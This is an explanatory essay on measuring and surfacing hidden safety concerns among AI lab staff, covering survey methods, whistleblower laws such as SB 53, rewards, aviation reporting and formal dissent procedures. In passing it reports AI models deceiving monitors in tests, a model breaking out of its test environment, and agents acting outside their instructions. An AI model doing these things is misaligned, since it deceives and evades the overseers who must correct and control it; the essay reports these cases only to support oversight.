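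Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that when people fear retaliation, randomised response should in theory work no better than asking directly, because respondents can ignore the coin flip meant to randomise their answers and give the safe answer. In the 2019 version of the paper, they reported that participants in their experiments did not behave as predicted, but came to do so once they could learn from one another.

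A method called hard garbling did better in laboratory tests. The survey software changes some answers to yes, so nobody has to say yes against their will. If it records a yes for a random 20% of people whatever they said, and 30% of staff are concerned, 44% of the recorded answers will be yes. Researchers know the 20% rate, so they can work back to the 30%. Anyone whose yes leaks can say the software recorded it.

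In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tried hard garbling in phone surveys at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. According to VoxDev, a website about development economics, they asked 2,245 workers about harassment by their direct supervisors. When asked directly, 1.5% reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threatening behaviour. Hard garbling raised these rates to about 6%, 7% and 14%.

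Direct questions had therefore missed roughly three quarters of the physical harassment that workers would report with better protection, but only about a third of the threats. AI researchers face very different risks from garment workers, but an ordinary questionnaire at a lab might miss the most sensitive concerns in the same way.

Employees can still have a reason to lie when they are protected as individuals. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites evidence that people can behave dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and notes that a rise in their lab's market value could be such a reward. An employee whose answer nobody can trace would still lose money if the published total alarmed investors.

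### Watching what happens when speaking gets cheaper

Researchers could also compare what people say before and after their shares vest or a contract stops restricting them. Most people's level of concern won't change on the day their shares vest, so a jump in warnings then would suggest that they had been keeping quiet for financial reasons.

Suppose the 1,000 juniors gave three warnings in the six months before vesting and nine in the six months after. If nothing else had changed, a concerned junior's chance of speaking would have tripled. But the share who are concerned would still be unknown. It could be 30%, with the chance of speaking rising from 1% to 3%, or 10%, with the chance rising from 3% to 9%. Researchers would also need a survey to estimate that share.

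OpenAI's release of former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in 2024 was a poor test because so much else happened that month. Vesting dates would provide a better test because they differ between employees. Researchers could compare people whose shares vest in March with colleagues whose shares vest in June, since the same news would reach both groups. Researchers would need the labs to share the dates, or employees to volunteer them.

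Vesting, though, removes only part of what current employees could lose. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI employs most of its staff at will, so it can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could then lose lucrative future payouts. A researcher whose first shares have vested may have a larger grant still to come. It would be cleaner to compare what former employees say before and after they sell their shares.

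### Surveys of lab staff

Little public evidence of this kind exists for AI labs. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) covered a government-commissioned report that found significant safety concerns among workers at some of the leading companies. One co-author of the report said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate", but we can't infer from this what share of the workforce was concerned.

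AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, developed the most relevant survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI can take part. The survey covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they can use. It was open in June 2026. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

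AIWI doesn't ask for names, so it uses other ways to check that respondents work at a lab. It looks at which recruitment route they came through and asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer. It also says it won't rank companies, which gives employees less reason to protect their employer's image.

The results will describe volunteers, not a random sample. People with a grievance may be especially likely to answer a survey from an organisation that helps whistleblowers, while the most frightened may stay away. AIWI's privacy promises could also put off careful readers, because it says it collects no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to catch fakes. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but may make it impossible to estimate what share of any one lab's staff is concerned.

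The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) also covers reporting channels, but its questionnaire appears to be for companies to fill in. A company can truthfully say it has an ethics officer even if no employee would trust that person with a concern.

A more dramatic figure shows what a sound survey would need. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared blacklisting and 40% feared losing equity or vesting.

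The figure comes from Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm. Three months earlier, *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) had revealed that the agency was pitching stories to journalists through publicists who did not exist. The agency admitted it, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026). The survey could still be accurate, but this is a good reason to check how the agency found its respondents before relying on the 82%.

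The wording is also too broad. "AI workers" could mean anyone from a researcher at a frontier lab to someone building a customer service chatbot. A person who once doubted an accuracy figure, said nothing in the meeting and emailed their manager an hour later would count towards the 82%.

In a sound survey, researchers would specify which labs they covered, invite all staff or a random sample, and publish how many replied. They would ask separately whether people had a serious concern, had raised it internally, and had taken it outside. They would list futility as well as fear among the possible reasons for silence, since federal employees cited futility more often than fear. To test the effect of career stage, they would also need each person's rank, length of service and vesting status, in categories broad enough that the combination would not identify anyone.

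### General worry and specific findings

When insiders can easily speak up, their silence gives less reason to suspect that they are hiding concerns. Hundreds of lab employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, and their leaders voice similar worries. Mills reports that Sam Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

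Suppose that 30% of a group are concerned and that only concerned people speak. If each concerned person has a 1% chance of speaking, someone who stays silent is still almost 30% likely to be concerned. If the chance of speaking is 80%, that likelihood falls to about 8%. So labs whose leaders and staff warn openly may have little undisclosed general worry about AI.

This inference is reasonable for Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has measured how likely their concerned employees are to speak up, and some worried people may not sign letters. The inference doesn't extend to labs where warnings are rare, because their staff may be either unworried or afraid to speak up. Comparing labs by number of warnings could make the most open lab look the most dangerous.

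Specific findings can stay hidden even at an open lab. Outsiders may know that researchers fear losing control of AI without knowing which model deceived its monitors, in what test, or what managers did about it. Far fewer insiders know such details than share the general worry, so silence is much more likely. If 300 people share a worry and each independently has a 1% chance of speaking, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 5%. If five people know about an alarming test result and each has a 3% chance of speaking, that chance is 86%. In practice people influence one another, and firing one member of a team of five could silence the others.

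So far, lab employees have given alarming opinions under their own names, but the details of unreleased models came from Mills's unnamed sources. The public learned of the monitoring warnings at OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack.

Some insiders disclose specific findings anonymously. AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which unnamed insiders raised AI safety concerns through journalists. It judged these concerns to be, if anything, more operationally specific than those of six named whistleblowers it had studied. By contrast, only 13% of the people in Beri and Baker's cases, which span many industries, reported anonymously. Counting only named critics would therefore miss much of the most useful information from AI labs. But AIWI could find only disclosures that journalists published, so its count doesn't show how much stayed inside the labs.

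People can also become less willing to share details while remaining just as worried. After OpenAI dismissed them in October, Korbak and colleagues wrote that its handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They have a personal stake in this account, but if they are right, a fall in warnings from OpenAI after October would not be evidence that its staff had become less concerned.

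## Laws, contracts and rewards that change the cost of speaking

Employees complained more about unsafe workplaces when higher unemployment benefits made dismissal less costly. Lawmakers can also make it easier to speak up by forbidding companies to punish people who report a danger, voiding contracts that require silence, or paying for useful information. These measures help people at different points in their careers, and most of them depend on which concerns the law lets an employee report.

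### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits AI poorly

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies, and federal protections mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed AI companies, but only if they report securities or shareholder fraud or a breach of financial regulators' rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Most state laws protect only people who report illegal acts, but New York's also covers those who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

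In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the attack on Hugging Face as an example. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned a government body beforehand that the model might break out of its test environment, because the employee would have been reporting a danger and not a crime.

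Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting people who report serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. They can also give companies new safety duties, so that hiding a danger becomes illegal and existing protections apply. California has partly adopted both approaches.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

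The law's main new protection is for "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model causing injury after its developer loses control of it, or deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Courts may have to decide, so engineers who notice something alarming may not know whether the law covers them until after they are fired. The law doesn't cover contractors, although labs often hire them to test models.

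Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
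- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a person orders a model to carry out doesn't count, however large. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, the wording also implies that a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report, while New York's law covers significant harm to even one person.

Employees covered by the law can report a catastrophic risk before anything has happened. The San Francisco Public Press, a local newspaper, reported that employees generally have to wait until someone has been hurt, but this seems to be a misreading. The incidents that require actual harm help to define which employees the law covers. Those employees need "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, which is less than proof. But estimating how many people an untested model might kill is hard,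 and Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball".

California already protected any employee who reported a violation of law to the government or to a manager. SB 53 gave AI companies new safety duties, so that protection now covers more people. The largest companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

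This partly resolves Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, in which a company misdescribed tests showing that its model could cripple critical infrastructure. If the model could do so without human supervision, any employee who reported the false statement to the state's attorney general would now probably be protected.

The law protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk only if they tell the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The term "federal authorities" may not include members of Congress. The law doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or private safety organisations.

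Telling the attorney general may not achieve much, because the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The low chance of results could discourage reports as much as fear does. Among US federal employees, the most common reason for staying silent was that they expected nothing to happen.

The largest developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates and brief officers and directors every quarter, except those the report accuses. But the law does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the employee, which may not be hard if only a small safety team can use the channel.

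An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues and can award legal fees. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaching the law's transparency rules.

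Commentators disagree about whether the employee could also win damages. The Institute for Law & AI expects so. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts more litigation over what employees can recover. SB 53 leaves remedies under other state laws available, which supports the Institute's view.

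### The September amendments

Earlier versions of SB 53 covered more people. The California Legislature's March 2025 draft counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on critical risks. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments between 2 and 5 September restricted the new protection to safety staff, although experts convened by Newsom had recommended covering all employees and contractors. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the newspaper he could not recall the details of the late changes.

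Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower scope. He said that more people might use the protections unfairly if too many qualified, and that the group took the labs' worries about trade secrets seriously. The safety staff who remain covered are probably the best judges of catastrophic risk.

The amendments made protection depend on a person's job, whatever their age or rank. A new recruit on a safety team is protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, while a veteran engineer on a product team may not be. Contractors, who often have little job security, have no protection under either part of the law unless a court decides they are employees.

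### Protection in the European Union

The EU's AI Act relies on a 2019 whistleblower directive. As adopted in 2024, the Act extended that directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026.

The directive covers contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which SB 53 does not. The Institute for Law & AI considers this protection important in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI.

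The directive applies to breaches of law, but this may leave a smaller gap than in the United States. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects insiders who go public if official channels have failed or the danger to the public is imminent.

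The EU's AI Office has the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. But the EU's whistleblowing directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it will be more useful to someone employed in Paris than to someone in San Francisco.

### Bills in the US Congress

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade some lawmakers that AI employees needed their own federal whistleblower law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill in May 2025. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and contractors at any rank and in any job.

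Whistleblowers could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. Anyone who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation.

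| | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Safety staff for catastrophic risks, all employees for legal violations | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants and some relatives | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Danger that breaks no law | Only above 50 casualties or $1 billion | Not directly | Yes, if substantial and specific |
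| Outside recipients | Attorney general and federal authorities | Public authorities, and the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Position | In force | Set to apply from August 2026 | Not passed by August 2026 |

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but would change several of its terms. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they believe no other federal whistleblower law contains. Under this wording, a whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence.

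They also want to protect people at outside organisations who test models without being paid by the lab, and people who report breaches of state AI laws. As written, the bill would not protect an employee whose only complaint was that a lab had violated SB 53.

Visas are another gap in protection, since many researchers can stay in the United States only while their employer sponsors them. Sarah Wynn-Williams was in this position when she worked at Facebook. Gitau and colleagues propose letting whistleblowers keep working in the country temporarily while their complaint is pending, because winning a case two years after being forced to leave would help them little. This would mainly benefit people who are not yet permanent residents, however senior they are.

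In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower provisions, but Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest. Congress had passed none of these measures when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

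In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing advanced AI (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasised federal testing of models. Her framework is a guide for future legislation but gives employees no rights by itself.

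### Contracts and shares

A contract can keep someone quiet even if no court would enforce it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 GAO report, which found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting concerns because they don't know which terms are unenforceable. Under Grassley's bill, nobody could sign away their right to report, but the bill would help only people who knew about it and were willing to risk a dispute.

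SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede people from contacting the SEC about possible securities violations, including through contract terms, whether or not the attempt works. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one with an $18 million penalty. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reports that whistleblowers complained that year that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI says it has since corrected its agreements.

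A similar rule for AI safety would let people talk to officials. Banning non-disparagement terms altogether would also let them criticise a lab in public. Either measure would mostly help departing employees who need their severance pay, as Jeffrey Wigand did at Brown & Williamson, because a rich executive can refuse to sign. But companies might offer less severance if it no longer bought silence, which would hurt people who had never planned to say anything.

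Shares raise a separate problem because they make up so much of the pay at AI labs. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median total pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. They think Grassley's bill would probably let a whistleblower recover vested shares that a company took back. Recovery of unvested shares is less certain because courts have sometimes treated their value as speculative.

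Suppose a lab promises a researcher $4 million in shares on the usual four-year schedule, then fires the researcher after 18 months, when $1.5 million has vested. A law that protects vested shares would secure that $1.5 million but not the remaining $2.5 million. It would matter most to people like Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earned shares but had few other savings. It would not help someone in their first year, before any shares have vested.

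Recent hires would benefit more from faster vesting. A lab could let shares vest monthly from the first day, so that a new employee who objected to something would never be waiting for one large payment. This would weaken employees' incentive to stay, which is a large part of why companies use vesting schedules. Gitau and colleagues suggest a narrower version that gives whistleblowers their unvested shares early if they prove retaliation, which they think could encourage reports as a cash reward does. This would also help senior employees, who may have the largest unvested grants.

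Publishing a whistleblowing policy costs a company much less. The policy can tell staff whom to approach, what they may share with outsiders and what will happen next. OpenAI published its policy in 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements, and AIWI is campaigning for other labs to publish theirs. SB 53 requires companies to inform covered employees of their legal rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

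Clear rules are probably most useful to new and junior staff, because senior people usually know which executive or board member to call. Publishing the policy also lets lawyers and outside researchers criticise it if it is weak, before anyone has to rely on it. But a company can usually rewrite its own policy, so a policy is a poor substitute for legal protection.

### Paying for information

The SEC's reward programme, which Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis, pays people for information about securities violations. Anyone can submit a tip, and those who use a lawyer can remain anonymous. If original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, the informant can claim between 10% and 30% of what the government collects.

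Much of the best evidence about rewards comes from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the law that the drug-industry whistleblowers used. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied more than 5,000 of these lawsuits, filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals-court decisions had made suing more lucrative in some parts of the country at different times. They compared courts there with courts elsewhere, which helped them separate the effect of money from national changes in fraud or enforcement.

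Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where the potential rewards had increased. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average claim, which suggests that the claims were worth pursuing, since the department can dismiss weak ones quickly. The share of cases it joined rose by about 3%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by a similar amount. A settlement doesn't prove that a claim was true, but a surge in baseless lawsuits should have lowered these figures.

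Dey and colleagues also traced what happened to up to 1,168 whistleblowers. In their lawsuits, employees reported being fired in more than a third of cases and facing no retaliation in only 21%. Among 89 with profiles on a professional networking site, the average whistleblower found another job within about a year. For 52% that job was at least as good as the old one, and for 10% it was worse. Another 21% became self-employed. About eight years after filing, 42% were working in a different industry.

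The researchers compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower over the following decade, a loss of up to $6,500 a year. The researchers estimated income from the typical income in each person's neighbourhood, so they would have missed a loss that did not make someone move. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of the estimated loss.

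These results are much less bleak than the stories of whistleblowers who lost their homes and careers, and they come from a far larger sample than the 17 named employees in the study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales. But $140,000 is an average, and someone whose case fails may get nothing. Rewards also take years to arrive, which makes them less useful to a young employee with no savings.

The same sum would have less effect at an AI lab, because it is about half of what the median Anthropic engineer apparently receives in shares each year. Rewards that come from penalties also offer nothing for reporting a danger that breaks no rule, since there is no penalty to share. Even if California paid informants 30% of an SB 53 fine, the most they could receive for one violation would be $300,000. A reward of that size might persuade a contractor or a junior employee, but probably not a senior researcher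 with millions of dollars in unvested shares.

### False reports, bypassed managers and leaks

Critics worry that rewards and strong protections encourage false reports, which waste companies' and regulators' time. Dey and colleagues' findings are good evidence against this in fraud cases but weaker evidence in AI cases, where an honest and well-informed person can predict a catastrophe that never comes. A regulator can check an invoice but needs technical experts to judge whether a model might escape its developer's control. SB 53 and Grassley's bill both require a reasonable belief, which should exclude invented claims without punishing people whose forecasts turn out wrong.

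Dey and colleagues found that when rewards rose, the share of whistleblowers who had first complained inside the company did not fall, although critics fear that rewards will lead employees to bypass their managers, who often understand a problem better than a regulator and could fix it sooner. Lawmakers can also encourage internal reports without requiring them. If someone reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of the internal report when deciding who reported first for a reward. Requiring internal reports would delay urgent warnings and give hostile managers time to identify and dismiss the employee.

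The most serious worry about disclosures at AI labs is that they could leak a trade secret, or show an attacker how to steal a model or make it help with a weapon. SB 53 limits this risk by protecting reports made to officials but not disclosures to the public. It also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other parts of government.

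Because of this secrecy, officials could fail to act on a warning without the public knowing about it. Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect someone who goes public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. The protection would not cover classified information. An employee who misjudged any of these conditions could still cause a damaging leak, which is a reason to make the official channels work well enough that few people need to go public.

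From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the warnings that covered employees have submitted.

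## Reporting systems that do not need a public whistleblower

Legal protection makes speaking less risky, but somebody still has to go first. Suppose all ten engineers on a team think a test result is dangerous, but each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have. The first will speak unprompted, the second needs one colleague to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first speaks, then the second, and soon all ten have spoken. But if the first engineer has just taken out a mortgage and now wants one colleague to go ahead, everyone is waiting for somebody else and nobody speaks.

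The sociologist Mark Granovetter published this kind of model in 1978, using a riot as his main example. An outsider who saw ten warnings from one team and none from the other might conclude that only the first team was worried, although both hold identical opinions. The model also fits the series of statements that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation.

Some organisations collect concerns in ways that don't require anyone to go first in public.

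### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the programme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots.

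Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send NASA a form describing what went wrong, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. Safety analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may telephone the sender with questions. NASA then returns the date-stamped strip, so the sender has proof of filing and NASA keeps no record of who wrote the report. The analysts remove the names of people and companies and generalize details such as the exact date before a report enters the public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

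FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. Pilots who break a rule can also avoid a fine or suspension if they report it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record a violation that it learns about some other way.

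NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The number of reports doesn't measure how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary and the ten-day rule gives pilots the most reason to report when they suspect that someone noticed their mistake.

An AI version of such a reporting system would need a host with technical expertise and no power to punish. One candidate is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models but doesn't regulate them. It would probably receive many reports. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) notes that new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August.

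The FAA waives its own penalties for pilots who report, but lab employees mostly fear their employer, so their immunity would have to cover dismissal and lawsuits for breaking confidentiality agreements. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it might not help someone reporting a danger that breaks no law.

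Removing names would also protect reporters much less than it does in aviation. NASA can publish a report about a crew that misheard an altitude near Denver because hundreds of crews fly there. A report that an unreleased model escaped its test environment in July could identify the lab and the five people who ran the test. The host might have to keep individual reports secret and publish only patterns across several labs, which would also protect trade secrets. But there are so few frontier labs that even a pattern might identify one of them.

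California has part of such a system. Under SB 53, developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but they get no immunity comparable to the pilots'. No government or lab appears to run a full system of this kind for AI employees.

### Formal dissent at the NRC and the FDA

NASA's system suits reports of mistakes and near misses, but someone who thinks their organisation is about to make a bad decision needs an answer from the people making it.

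The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has two procedures that let employees dissent without going public. When a document needs an employee's approval, the employee can refuse and explain why in writing, which the agency calls a non-concurrence. The official responsible for the document has to address the objection before issuing it. Employees who disagree with an established decision can file a differing professional opinion. A manager then appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the decision, including one from a list the dissenter proposes. The panel investigates and reports to a senior official, who replies in writing. The dissenter can appeal to the top of the agency and ask the agency to publish the file.

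Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both procedures. He argued that nearby earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until its owner showed it was safe. He filed his formal opinion in 2013. The panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014, shortly after the Associated Press revealed the dispute. Peck didn't change the decision, but he got a dated record of his concern and a reasoned reply, and few of the tobacco scientists had either.

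Scientists at the FDA first take a dispute up their own management chain. If that fails, they can appeal to an agency-wide board, which advises the commissioner. In 2016 Ellis Unger, a senior official in the FDA's drug centre, appealed against a decision by the centre's head, Janet Woodcock, to approve eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. Unger thought the evidence did not show that it worked. The commissioner deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA published the internal arguments when it approved the drug. Doctors could therefore read Unger's objection from the start, whereas they learned of Edward Scolnick's doubts about Vioxx through lawsuits.

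Employees who have a right to dissent may still fear using it. In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists surveyed FDA scientists, and nearly 1,000 replied, about one in six of those contacted. Around 40% said they could not publicly raise concerns about public health without fearing retaliation, and more than a third said the same about raising them inside the agency. Unhappy scientists may have been more likely to reply. In the NRC's own reviews of its procedures, some employees who had used them believed that their appraisals or careers had suffered. Reviewers usually know who filed, so the first person to raise a concern still takes a risk.

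A lab could copy most of this without telling outsiders anything, so trade secrets are less of an obstacle than in a national reporting system. It would need to give staff a written right to object before it trains or releases a model, set a deadline for the answer, and send a copy to the board. Under a non-concurrence rule, the OpenAI executives who reportedly dismissed the monitoring warnings before the Hugging Face attack would have had to give their reason in a signed statement.

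Small teams make independent review harder. If only five people understand a test and they all work together, the lab can't easily find three impartial judges among them. It could bring in outside experts under confidentiality terms, but a panel that takes four months would be little use if the model ships in six weeks.

Labs have adopted parts of this. Anthropic's safety policy has let staff report possible breaches anonymously, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel. But an employee who thinks the company is following an inadequate policy has no breach to report. No frontier lab appears to have published a dissent procedure as formal as the NRC's.

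### Information escrow

*Information Escrows* (2012), by the law professor Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, proposed a more direct answer to the first-speaker problem. A person deposits a report with a trusted intermediary, which forwards it only if a set number of matching reports arrive. Someone who would speak only if one other person did can file with a threshold of two. The intermediary then holds the report until a second person files a matching one and forwards both together, so neither person has to go first.

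From 2015, Callisto, an American non-profit, ran a reporting system for sexual assault on university campuses. Students could write a time-stamped account and save it, send it to their university at once, or have Callisto send it only if another student named the same attacker. Callisto reported that about 15% of those who chose matching found a match. It also reported that survivors who visited its site were about five times as likely as others to report to their university, and did so after about four months on average, compared with eleven months nationally. These are the organisation's own figures, and students who look for a reporting website are probably already thinking about reporting, so the comparisons can't show how much Callisto changed behaviour. The matches are better evidence, since each one connected people who had asked not to report alone.

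Callisto later redesigned the service to encrypt entries so that it can't read them before a match. This removes another reason for distrust, the fear that the intermediary might leak or a court might demand its files. After a match, a counsellor contacts each person separately to explain their legal options.

An escrow for AI employees would need a way to tell when two reports concern the same problem. Callisto can match reports on an attacker's phone number or social media account, but two engineers may describe the same failure in different words. They could choose from a list of models and types of danger, and save the details for a regulator. The escrow would then hold few secrets, and fewer people would have to worry that filing a report would breach a confidentiality agreement.

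The chance of reaching a threshold of two reports depends heavily on how many people know about the danger. Suppose each of them has a 10% chance of filing, independently of the others. If 40 people know, the chance that at least two file is about 92%. If five people know, it is only about 8%, while the chance that at least one files is 41%. A threshold of two would therefore block most warnings from a small team, unless knowing that they would not be alone made people much more willing to file. For the gravest dangers, a threshold of one may be better, although it would reduce the escrow to a confidential hotline.

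A manager could also file a fake report to find out who else had complained. Callisto's redesign suggests a remedy, in which a counsellor contacts each person separately and doesn't have to tell them about the others.

No lab or government appears to have tried an escrow for AI concerns. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously, but it doesn't hold reports until others match them. Open letters come closer to an escrow when the organisers collect names privately and publish only once they have enough, because each signer knows that they won't be alone. That works for a shared opinion such as the one in the July 2026 letter, but a letter with hundreds of signers is poorly suited to describing a confidential test result.

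### Auditors who can question staff

If an auditor asks every member of a team the same questions in private, no one has to volunteer, and a manager cannot tell who raised a concern by seeing who was interviewed. A 1970 law lets US workplace safety inspectors question employees privately. AI auditors have no such law, so what they may ask depends on what each company agrees to.

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording lets each company decide whether the auditors may speak to staff, which staff, and whether a manager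 or lawyer can sit in. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

Anthropic has gone further than the accord. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promising that September to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said such evaluators could follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, and "speak directly to employees".

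Сизов reports that Anthropic gave six people from METR laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic said it encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture.

METR had interviewed key Anthropic employees for its review of a 2025 risk report, but for a review published in October 2026 it worked from Anthropic's internal report alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed that review. They said that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.

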